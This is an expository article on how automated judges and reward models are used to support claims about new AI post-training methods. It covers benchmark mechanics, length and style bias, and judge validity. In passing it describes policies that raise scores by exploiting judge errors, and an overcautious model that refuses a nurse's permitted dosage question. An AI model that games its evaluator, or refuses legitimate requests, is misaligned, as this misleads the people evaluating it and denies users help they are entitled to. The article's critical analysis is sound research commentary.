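# Automated judges as evidence for claims about new AI training methods

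## How a judge's score becomes a claim about a training method

An automated judge is a program that grades the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a question and one or more answers and returns a score or a preference. This costs a few cents and requires no human reader. Researchers who propose new training methods often base their main claim on such grades. They train one model with the new method and another with an established one, have a judge grade both models' answers, and report that the first model scored higher. They may then conclude that the new method makes models more helpful. That conclusion is justified only under certain conditions, most of which can be tested by experiment.

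### Post-training and its judges

Developers first train a language model to complete text, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Post-training covers every parameter update after that. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes its aim as turning the text-completion program into a useful assistant. Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better one. Many new method papers propose a variant of this second stage, and they often use two earlier variants as baselines. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) adjusts the model directly from the marked pairs, using a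 frozen copy of the starting model for comparison. SimPO (2024) removes the need for that copy. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

A reward model is one of the two main kinds of judge. Developers make one by retraining a language model to output a single number instead of text. The training data are preferences: for each prompt, one answer that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. Training pushes the number *r* for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one, usually by treating the gap as a statement about probability:

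P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy then trains to produce answers to which the reward model gives high numbers.

The other kind, the LLM judge, is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes it as a function R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the C's are candidate answers and R is the verdict, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. The judge grades a single candidate on its own and compares two or more. The survey also reports that developers use LLM judges to supply training signals, so one paper can use an LLM judge both as the training judge, whose preferences shape the policy, and as the evaluation judge, whose scores are the evidence.

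A judge can grade one answer at a time or compare two, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-offs in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but it may miss subtle differences, and its scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the two answers can sway the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it returned the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. They suggest asking twice, with the answers swapped, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. They also describe a third method, in which the judge receives a correct solution to grade against. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that reward models, like single-answer graders,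 score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

Turning many verdicts into one figure takes a little arithmetic. If a verdict counts 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, the win rate is the average verdict over all prompts, as a percentage. Where several models have played one another, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model instead. This gives each model a strength β and supposes that

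P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed verdicts most probable, and sorting the models by strength gives a ranking. Models of equal strength each have a 50% win rate against the other, and a gap of 0.41 gives the stronger model a 60% win rate. Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same relation on a different scale, where a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. Reward-model training also uses this formula, with the reward as an answer's strength. A single ranking assumes that if model A beats model B, A also beats every model that B beats. Feuer and colleagues point out that preferences between texts are not always consistent in this way.

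### How the common benchmarks run

Three LLM-judge benchmarks supply much of the evidence in method papers. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Method papers usually report an average mark out of ten. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of AlpacaEval with 805 instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

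Dubois and colleagues added a correction because the raw win rate favored longer answers. When they told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers were equally long. On that measure, the detailed answers scored 51.6%. Papers now usually report both the raw and corrected win rates.

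Arena-Hard is the most elaborate of the three. It was made by LMSYS, the group that also launched Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how the group sorted 200,000 user queries from the site into more than 4,000 topics and had language models rate the prompts on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The group then kept 250 topics with high average ratings and drew two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

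To test a model, the evaluator collects its answers to all 500 prompts. The judge, by default a GPT-4 Turbo preview model from November 2023, receives each answer next to one from an older GPT-4. It writes its own answer to the prompt, compares the two it was given, and chooses one of five labels, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". A heavy loss lowers the score more than a narrow one. The evaluator repeats every comparison with the answers in the opposite order, for 1,000 judgments in all. The program fits a Bradley–Terry model to these judgments to estimate the tested model's strength, then converts that strength into a win rate against the older GPT-4, which scores 50 by construction. To estimate the margin of error, it resamples the judgments 100 times and recomputes the score each time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model on which many method papers build, scored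 20.6, with an interval from 18.1 to 22.4. One evaluation cost about $25. Judging the same answers three times moved another model's score by only 0.3 points, so the judge's randomness has little effect here.

In both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the judge usually compares each of a method paper's two models with the same third model, rather than with each other. The paper then subtracts one win rate from the other and reports the difference as the improvement. This difference may not match the result the judge would give if it compared the two models' answers side by side.

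### How often papers rely on judges, and how often they check them

In the first version of *Style Outweighs Substance* (September 2024), Feuer and colleagues surveyed 19 post-training papers and reported that about 80% relied exclusively on pairwise preferences. Their table supports that figure for the 2024 papers (eight of ten), but the share across all 19 is 63% (12 papers). These counts include preferences from human voters. LLM judges were the only evidence in seven of the ten papers from 2024 and three of the eight from 2023. This rise is suggestive at best, because the 19 papers are the methods discussed in the study, not a random sample.

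The habit persists in papers from 2026. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a new state of the art among the methods it compares. On AlpacaEval 2, its method won 25.15% of comparisons and DPO won 24.60%, a difference of between four and five verdicts on 805 instructions. Its lead on Arena-Hard was larger, at 2.6 points over the runner-up. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), automated evaluators chose the training examples, keeping 1,871 of 54,236 candidate answers. Judges then supplied most of the headline results, which also included one test of instruction following that a program can check. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) still grades AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4 preview model of November 2023 and takes the rival methods' scores from the SimPO paper.

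Keeping an old judge allows new results to be compared with published ones. *LSC-DPO* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It reran Arena-Hard on the SimPO team's released models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every model with preference optimisation scored below the plain SFT baseline, although the same models beat that baseline on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The paper then uses AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as its main evaluations.

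Some papers do not treat small gaps in scores as gains. In *AdaDPO* (2026), the new method scores 8.03 on MT-Bench against DPO's 8.01, and 41.5% on Arena-Hard against DPO's 42.9%, with overlapping intervals. The paper treats neither result as a difference between the methods and bases its case for the new method on AlpacaEval 2.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger count that covers the wider field of language generation. It used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation (43%). Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 (37.4%) compared its verdicts with human ones. Another 246 had no human evaluation. The remaining 179 used both but never compared them, though about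 three quarters of these could have, because they had scored at least one criterion both ways.

The abstract of that study gives a lower figure, fewer than 8%, but this is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge and so had nothing to validate. The 16% figure for 2025 is also a share of all that year's papers; among those that used a judge, the share is roughly one in three. The extraction is imperfect, as human annotators agreed with it on whether a validation was present in 88.9% of 90 papers. The sample covers dialogue, translation, summarisation and similar work, so its rates do not carry over directly to papers on training methods.

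A paper that doesn't validate its judge can still rely on validation done by others. For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between their length-controlled scores and Chatbot Arena's human ranking. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and the same ranking. This is real evidence, and relying on it is reasonable in principle. But those checks ranked models from many developers, some of them far apart in ability, while a method paper typically compares two versions of one small model, with scores a point or two apart.

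### The argument from score to claim

Educational testing has long faced the question of what a score entitles anyone to conclude. On the account of the measurement theorist Michael Kane, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test that produced it. The same AlpacaEval result may support "this judge prefers these answers" and fail to support "this method makes models more useful". Kane's procedure is to write out the steps from score to conclusion first and then look for evidence on each. For a new training method the steps are these:

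1. The judge scores the new method's outputs higher than the baseline's.
2. What the judge rewards is what the claim is about.
3. The judge agrees with the reference standard closely enough to detect a difference of the size claimed.
4. The judge's errors fall equally on both arms.

Therefore the new method improves utility.

Utility here means how well answers serve the person who asked. The reference standard is what a judge's verdicts are checked against, such as human labels, known correct answers or the outcome of a task. The arms are the two models being compared, one trained with the new method and one without it.

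A results table directly addresses only the first premise, and even that premise takes some care to check. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of up to 1.5 points from the random choice of prompts. Part of that error cancels when both models answer the same prompts, but a half-point lead still needs a statistical test before it can be treated as real.

The second premise links what was measured to what the abstract claims. Feuer and colleagues report that recent papers have used preference scores to claim better instruction following, less harm, improved reasoning, and more accurate responses. None of these is the same as being preferred. Zheng and colleagues, however, call human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility". That is plausible when readers can tell a good answer from a bad one, but less plausible when they asked because they did not know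 the answer.

Premises 3 and 4 both concern the judge's mistakes, but the two kinds of mistake have different effects. Under premise 3, a judge might pass 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. If the baseline gives 50 good answers in a hundred and the new model gives 60, the judge passes 55 of the baseline's answers and 60 of the new model's. The measured gap is five instead of the true ten, but it still favors the new model and is detectable with enough prompts. This kind of inaccuracy mostly causes researchers to miss improvements.

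Suppose both models give 60 good answers in a hundred, and the judge passes 80% of the good answers from each. If the new model's bad answers are more persuasive, the judge might pass 55% of them, compared with 30% of the baseline's. It then passes 70 of the new model's answers and 60 of the baseline's, a ten-point gain even though the new model is no better. Testing on more prompts would only make this false result look more certain. The judge's error rates do not have to be identical for the two models, because errors that favour the baseline do not undermine a win for the new method, and a small imbalance cannot explain a large gap. The claim is in doubt when an imbalance favouring the new model could be as large as the reported improvement. The judge's overall accuracy cannot rule this out, because it averages over both models.

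Evidence for each premise has to concern the same comparison. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that an inference is not automatically well supported just because each of its steps is. For example, one study might show that a judge agrees with people about chatbots from rival companies, and another that the judge prefers a new variant of DPO to the old one. Both findings can be correct without establishing that people would prefer the new variant, because nobody has checked the judge on answers like those in the second study.

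The way researchers build the models they compare can make a judge's errors unequal across them for two reasons. First, if the judge or a closely related model wrote or selected the training data for one arm, that arm may learn to produce the kind of answer the judge overrates. Second, a policy trained for a judge's approval can raise its score either by giving better answers or by finding answers that the judge wrongly passes. In both cases premise 4 fails, because a baseline with no such tie to the judge gets no matching increase in score.

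## Being preferred and being useful

A paper's conclusion that a training method "improves utility" could mean that a judge preferred the new model's answers, that people would prefer them, or that the answers serve people better by being right more often, finishing more of the task or leaving the reader better informed. Premise 2 has to connect a judge's preference to how well the answers serve people.

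Papers on safety training tend to conclude that a model is still as helpful as before if its win rate barely moves after it is trained to refuse harmful requests. Helpfulness here means what people can still get done with the model, and a judge's score is the weakest evidence of that when the model refuses a request.

### A model that refuses more politely

Suppose safety training has made a model overcautious. A nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the model politely declines, explains its concern and suggests a pharmacist. People may well prefer this to a curt refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that came with explanations and alternatives. But the nurse still doesn't have the answer. People can prefer a model that refuses politely to one that refuses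 curtly even if it isn't much more useful, and both are less useful to the nurse than a model that answers.

LLM judges have rated refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than people have. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, decide 49,938 single-turn comparisons that Chatbot Arena visitors had voted on. A classifier identified ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no live data. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons with human voters, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. Voters declared far more ties than the judges did, which accounts for some of the gap. When ties are excluded, ethical refusals had 0.16 wins per loss with people, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. For technical refusals, the three ratios were much closer together,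 at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.37.

Pasch also estimated the effect of a refusal, holding answer length and a few other features constant. An ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when people judged and by 12 when GPT-4o did. If safety training added ethical refusals on a tenth of a benchmark's prompts, these estimates imply that the model's win rate would drop by about 3.2 points with human judges and 1.2 with GPT-4o. The smaller drop is within the standard error of a typical AlpacaEval score, so a paper using GPT-4o as the judge could report no detectable loss of helpfulness even though the model had stopped answering a tenth of the prompts.

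Pasch doesn't say whether the voters or the judges are right, and points out that a refusal can protect children or meet a legal duty even when the person asking dislikes it. Those are good reasons to refuse some requests, but they concern safety, and a paper that counts a refusal as a gain in safety should not also count it as help to the person refused. Wording can also distort safety scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless. Polite phrasing might therefore improve a model's scores for both safety and helpfulness.

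Models still commonly refuse requests on ethical grounds. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 pairs of queries and responses and found that most of the models tested justified their refusals this way. The share of harmless requests that a model still fulfils correctly would be more direct evidence that its helpfulness is intact.

### Style, facts and the overall verdict

Refusals are a small part of benchmarks. For ordinary answers, the most detailed evidence on what judges reward comes from *Style Outweighs Substance*, which Feuer and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They ran three kinds of test, all with Arena-Hard.

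In one experiment, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to ask for a preference on each of five criteria and an overall preference, without specifying how to weigh the criteria. Most of the models being judged were versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training. The researchers then measured how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, and averaged the results over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from mid-2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

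| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The striking figure for style does not prove that style decided the verdicts. The same judge produced all the ratings, and it may have rated style highly because it already favoured the answer, as human raters often do. Correctness also tracked the overall score closely. The models ranged from a tiny one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and across such a wide range almost all good qualities improve together.

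Editing the answers gives better evidence of cause and effect. Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of their highest-scoring model's answers. For three sets, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers to be repetitive and bland, as short as possible, or sarcastic, under instructions not to change the factual claims. For the fourth, the researchers changed one salient fact in each answer, for example by turning a condition that always held into one that never did. GPT-4o mini then judged the results.

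| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One salient fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These edits differ in size. Sarcasm affects every sentence, whereas a planted error may affect only one, and compression may have removed useful explanation along with the padding. GPT-4o mini was a small model and may not have known some of the facts. The percentages therefore don't measure how much judges in general favor tone over accuracy, but they do show that this judge penalized errors only lightly, even though an error could make an answer useless or worse. A modest improvement in presentation might have been enough to offset that penalty.

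The remaining test compared judge scores with results on questions that have known answers. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") for this test from 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three models that had been through supervised fine-tuning on different datasets and measured each before and after DPO.

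| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

World knowledge fell in all three models, by more than the margin of error on either score. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from noise. Safety improved, though only the Magpie model gained much. Arena-Hard scores rose by half in one model, more than doubled in another and nearly tripled in the third. Anyone who saw only the Arena-Hard scores would think that DPO had greatly improved these models.

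The abstract goes further and reports that LLM-judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The table does not support so broad a statement, because safety rose alongside Arena-Hard in every row, and rose most where Arena-Hard did. It does support the narrower claim that a judge's score can rise steeply while a model gets worse at something its users need, and this still damages premise 2. All three runs used the same preference dataset and models of the same size. Feuer and colleagues found that some other methods did better than DPO, although none matched or beat the starting model on every measure.

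SOS-Bench also measures utility only indirectly, using world knowledge as a proxy for honesty and instruction following as a proxy for helpfulness. A two-point drop in exam-style knowledge matters to someone asking about a medicine but hardly matters to someone who wants a cover letter.

### Length bias and its correction

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature of style, partly because it is easy to count. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, traced the preference for long answers to the training data. In 14 widely used preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. The researchers also had ten reward models score GPT-4's answers in concise, ordinary and detailed versions. All ten gave the detailed version the highest score and the concise one the lowest. Training on such scores rewards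 a policy for writing longer answers.

Longer answers often contain more information, so preferring them can be reasonable. Hu and colleagues found that pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate, as did padding it with loosely related detail, so the judge's preference did not depend on length alone. Yet a prompt asking GPT-4 for fuller, better-developed answers raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 70%, with no change to the model. A training method that taught a model to write such answers could produce a similar gain.

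AlpacaEval's length correction tries to separate length from everything else. Written out, the regression that Dubois and colleagues use is as follows, where *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline and *x* the instruction:

P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Here "logistic" is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this pair. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional stretch of text counts for less than the one before. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ's account for some models handling hard instructions better than others. The corrected win rate leaves out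 the φ term.

Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps φ from growing too large. Without it, a developer could game the score by cutting answers short whenever the model was doing badly, because the regression would attribute the poor verdicts to length and correct the score upwards.

The correction removes much of the problem. When Dubois and colleagues asked the GPT-4 baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its ordinary answers fell to 22.9% without the correction, but only to 41.9% with it. Claude 2.1 remained more sensitive, with a corrected win rate of 18.2% when asked for concise answers and 30.3% when asked for detailed ones. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the target length given to a trained Llama-3-8B model moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%, a difference larger than the gains many method papers report.

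Correcting for length can also hide a real improvement. If a new method teaches a model to add a warning about drug interactions, the answer becomes both longer and more useful, and the regression may attribute part of the improvement to length. Hu and colleagues propose instead comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. When they tested models of three sizes before and after DPO, DPO still raised the win rate, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval, because some of its apparent benefit had come from longer answers. Matching lengths does not show whether the extra text was useful, and neither method corrects for formatting, confidence or tone.

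### Newer judges

The judges in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer judges differ in some ways. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a negligible amount in each, less than 0.011, though it cautions that this result comes from one grading prompt and one way of measuring the bias. It also tested judges on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so at least some recent judges can put correctness first when the task calls for it.

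Formatting still has a strong effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred answers with headings, bullet points and other markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content, choosing the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is very small, but the gap between the humans and most of the judges is wide.

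A judge can also ignore irrelevant changes without noticing important ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities by editing single sentences from four domains. Some edits changed only the formatting, word order or register. Others made a claim overreach its evidence, either by widening it ("in this basin" becomes "in all basins") or by making it more certain ("may improve" becomes "improves"). Three people who did not know which sentence had been edited decided whether the meaning had changed. Seven judges then graded how well each claim fitted its evidence.

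At a comparable level of stability, the judges correctly kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the superficial edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They were worst at noticing the removal of a hedge such as "may", which misleads readers by adding unjustified confidence. They changed their verdict on only 21% of these edits. The best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of meaningful edits. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so the strongest judges of 2026 might do considerably better. The task was also narrower than grading a whole answer.

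On long technical reports, recent judges seem to lean the opposite way from the judges of 2024. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a site where people upload a dataset and a question, receive two complete analyses from different AI agents and vote for one. They then gave 500 of these pairs to three current judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. People also favoured reports with more pages more than the judges did. The judges leaned more than people towards analyses that had used more tools and produced more files, and their written explanations stressed validation and statistical support.

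In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these, and the judges in 25 to 29. In one case, all three judges preferred the report with weaker charts, two of them because it did not treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same. But the same judges had rated which reports were more correct and could be expected to choose those, so their choices don't show that they care more about substance than people do. Sun and colleagues did not check the analyses independently, and extra validation steps can themselves be a kind of presentation. The result shows that people and judges reward different things, but not which of them picked the more useful report.

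### When the judge is faithful to preference

A defender of judge benchmarks can accept nearly all of this. Arena-Hard was designed to predict human votes, and it does so well. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena across eight leading models. If people also like polished, thorough answers, then rewarding polish helps a judge predict their votes. Its scores would support the claim that people prefer the new model, but it would be a mistake to treat that preference as usefulness.

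The same comparison included LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Their rankings agreed closely with each other and much less with either preference ranking.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
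| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

This pattern fits the defender's account, since the measures appear to fall into two families, with the judge and the voters in the same one. It also suggests that the judge doesn't fully match the voters, because human votes tracked the known-answer tests more closely than the judge's scores did. Eight models are too few to be sure of either point. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, and the interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

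Preference is also a reasonable thing to measure. People who ask for a toast, a bedtime story or a friendlier version of an email know best whether they got what they wanted. Even for factual questions, a clear and courteous explanation is more useful than an obnoxious one with the same content, so some of the penalty for sarcasm in Feuer's experiment was deserved. For such qualities, a high score from a judge that predicts votes accurately is evidence of usefulness. That evidence is weaker when the reader can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

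### Human votes as a reference standard

Arena (2026), the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, has acknowledged this weakness. In July it introduced a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, because voters seldom have time to check what they read. For a random sample of comparisons, a program splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims already known to be true or false.

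The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole, and beats one whose claims are false on the whole. Arena then fits one Bradley–Terry model to both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − *w*) · L_votes + *w* · L_facts

plus a small term that keeps the estimates stable. Each L measures how badly a set of model strengths fits one kind of result. The default weight *w* is 0.25. At zero the ranking depends only on votes, and at one only on factual accuracy.

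Arena's agents checked more than two million claims. In ordinary text conversations, 87% were true, and answers contained about five claims on average, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models that won more votes were slightly more accurate, but Arena describes votes and accuracy as "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. A long answer full of facts can win the vote and still contain more mistakes. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions, where many readers would struggle to spot an error.

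Length control removes the effect of length, which may have swayed the judge, whether or not that effect did any harm. The factuality adjustment instead measures the harm directly, so an accurate, well-presented answer keeps all its votes.

Accuracy alone would be a poor substitute for votes. Arena notes that a refusal is entirely factual even though voters dislike it, so the nurse's polite non-answer would score well. The score also averages over claims, so several trivial truths can outweigh one dangerous error. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a true claim as one that credible internet sources verify. Automatic agents do the checking, so the new standard depends on another kind of judge. Arena does not derive the 25% weight from any measurement of what users need. The combined ranking is optional and is not the default.

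Other evidence also suggests that votes partly reflect presentation. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program to predict MT-Bench's human votes from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, without assessing what the answers said. It matched 67.4% of the votes, where guessing would match half. A judge could therefore agree with many human votes without understanding the answers. This doesn't prove that people voted for length or formatting, since better answers may also be longer and better organised, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. Developers can also tailor models to win votes. In April 2025, Arena disclosed that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model "customized" to optimise for human preference (Willison, 2025).

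Chehbouni and colleagues extend this kind of doubt to the validation of LLM judges in general. Most studies of these judges rely on convergent validity, which means that a new measure gains support by agreeing with an established one. That reasoning works only if the established measure is sound, and they argue that human ratings of text often are not, because researchers define criteria loosely or not at all and annotators interpret them differently.

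Its main example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later studies gave LLM judges other definitions of fluency, scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or only two summaries to compare. These studies reported how well the judges' scores matched the human ones, although the people and the judges had done different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations can look too high when the human raters are unsure.

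This is a position paper, and its examples come mostly from summarisation, annotation and safety rather than from comparisons of training methods. Flawed human ratings can still contain information, and the flaws matter less when people are judging something they can see for themselves. But the paper's argument does imply that agreement with people isn't enough to show that a measure is right. The paper also lists other tests, including predictive validity, which is whether a score forecasts something that should follow if the measure is right. For a claim about utility, that could be whether the code ran, the patient understood the instructions, or the person had to ask again.

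## Agreement with people and between judges

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. Most studies use human votes as the reference standard, although votes measure usefulness imperfectly. Premise 3 requires enough agreement to detect a difference of the size a paper claims. A judge can agree with people about individual answers without agreeing about which model is better overall, and vice versa.

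### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure for individual verdicts is percentage agreement, the share of comparisons in which the judge and a person choose the same answer. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two raters who each pick the first answer half the time would agree on 50% of comparisons by chance, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. The correction is larger when one verdict is very common. If a safety judge and a human reviewer each call 95% of responses harmless, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

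For rankings, many studies use Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Nine models form 36 pairs. Kendall's tau is 0.89 if the judge and the voters agree on the order of 34 pairs, 0.67 if they agree on 30, and 0.17 if they agree on 21. Other papers report Spearman's correlation, which is usually higher for the same two rankings. Dubois and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, and a later study of the same benchmark found a tau of 0.87.

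### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose people would prefer model A's answer to model B's in 55% of comparisons, and a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. A then wins 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of the judge's verdicts. A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from five points to two. The errors mainly increase the number of verdicts the test needs. A five-point lead exceeds the usual 95% margin of error after about 400 verdicts, and a two-point lead after about 2,400. If a share *e* of the verdicts is wrong at random, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and the number of verdicts needed is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 2*e*)².

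Another judge might agree with people on 90% of comparisons but make all its errors in B's favour, perhaps because it overrates B's formatting. A would then win only 45% of the verdicts. Collecting more verdicts would narrow the 95% interval around this wrong result, from about 40–50% after 400 verdicts to 44.5–45.5% after 40,000. This judge would rank the two models incorrectly even though it agrees with people more often than the judge with 70% agreement, which ranks them correctly.

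Published error bars rarely cover this second problem. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that confidence intervals for judge scores usually reflect only the random choice of questions, as if the judge were perfectly accurate. The paper also finds that a judge's consistency is enough to make the correct ranking recoverable when there are only two possible scores, such as pass and fail, but not when there are three or more.

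### Where judges do well

Early studies measured agreement on individual verdicts. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on writing and role-play questions about as often as people agreed with one another, but less often on mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4 and the models it graded are now out of date, and later studies have directly tested agreement on rankings.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. Each judge scored 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and the resulting ranking was compared with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83, which means that it put about one pair of models in twelve in the opposite order from Chatbot Arena. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters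 did nearly as well, at 0.80 and 0.82. These figures are slightly inflated because the leaderboard shows each judge model with the prompt and scoring method that worked best for it.

Gera and colleagues found that the judges that did best on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, were not always the best at ranking models. How the judge was asked mattered nearly as much as which language model was used. Asking for a score from 0 to 100, or for a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", generally worked better than asking the judge to compare an answer with one from an older GPT-4, as Arena-Hard does.

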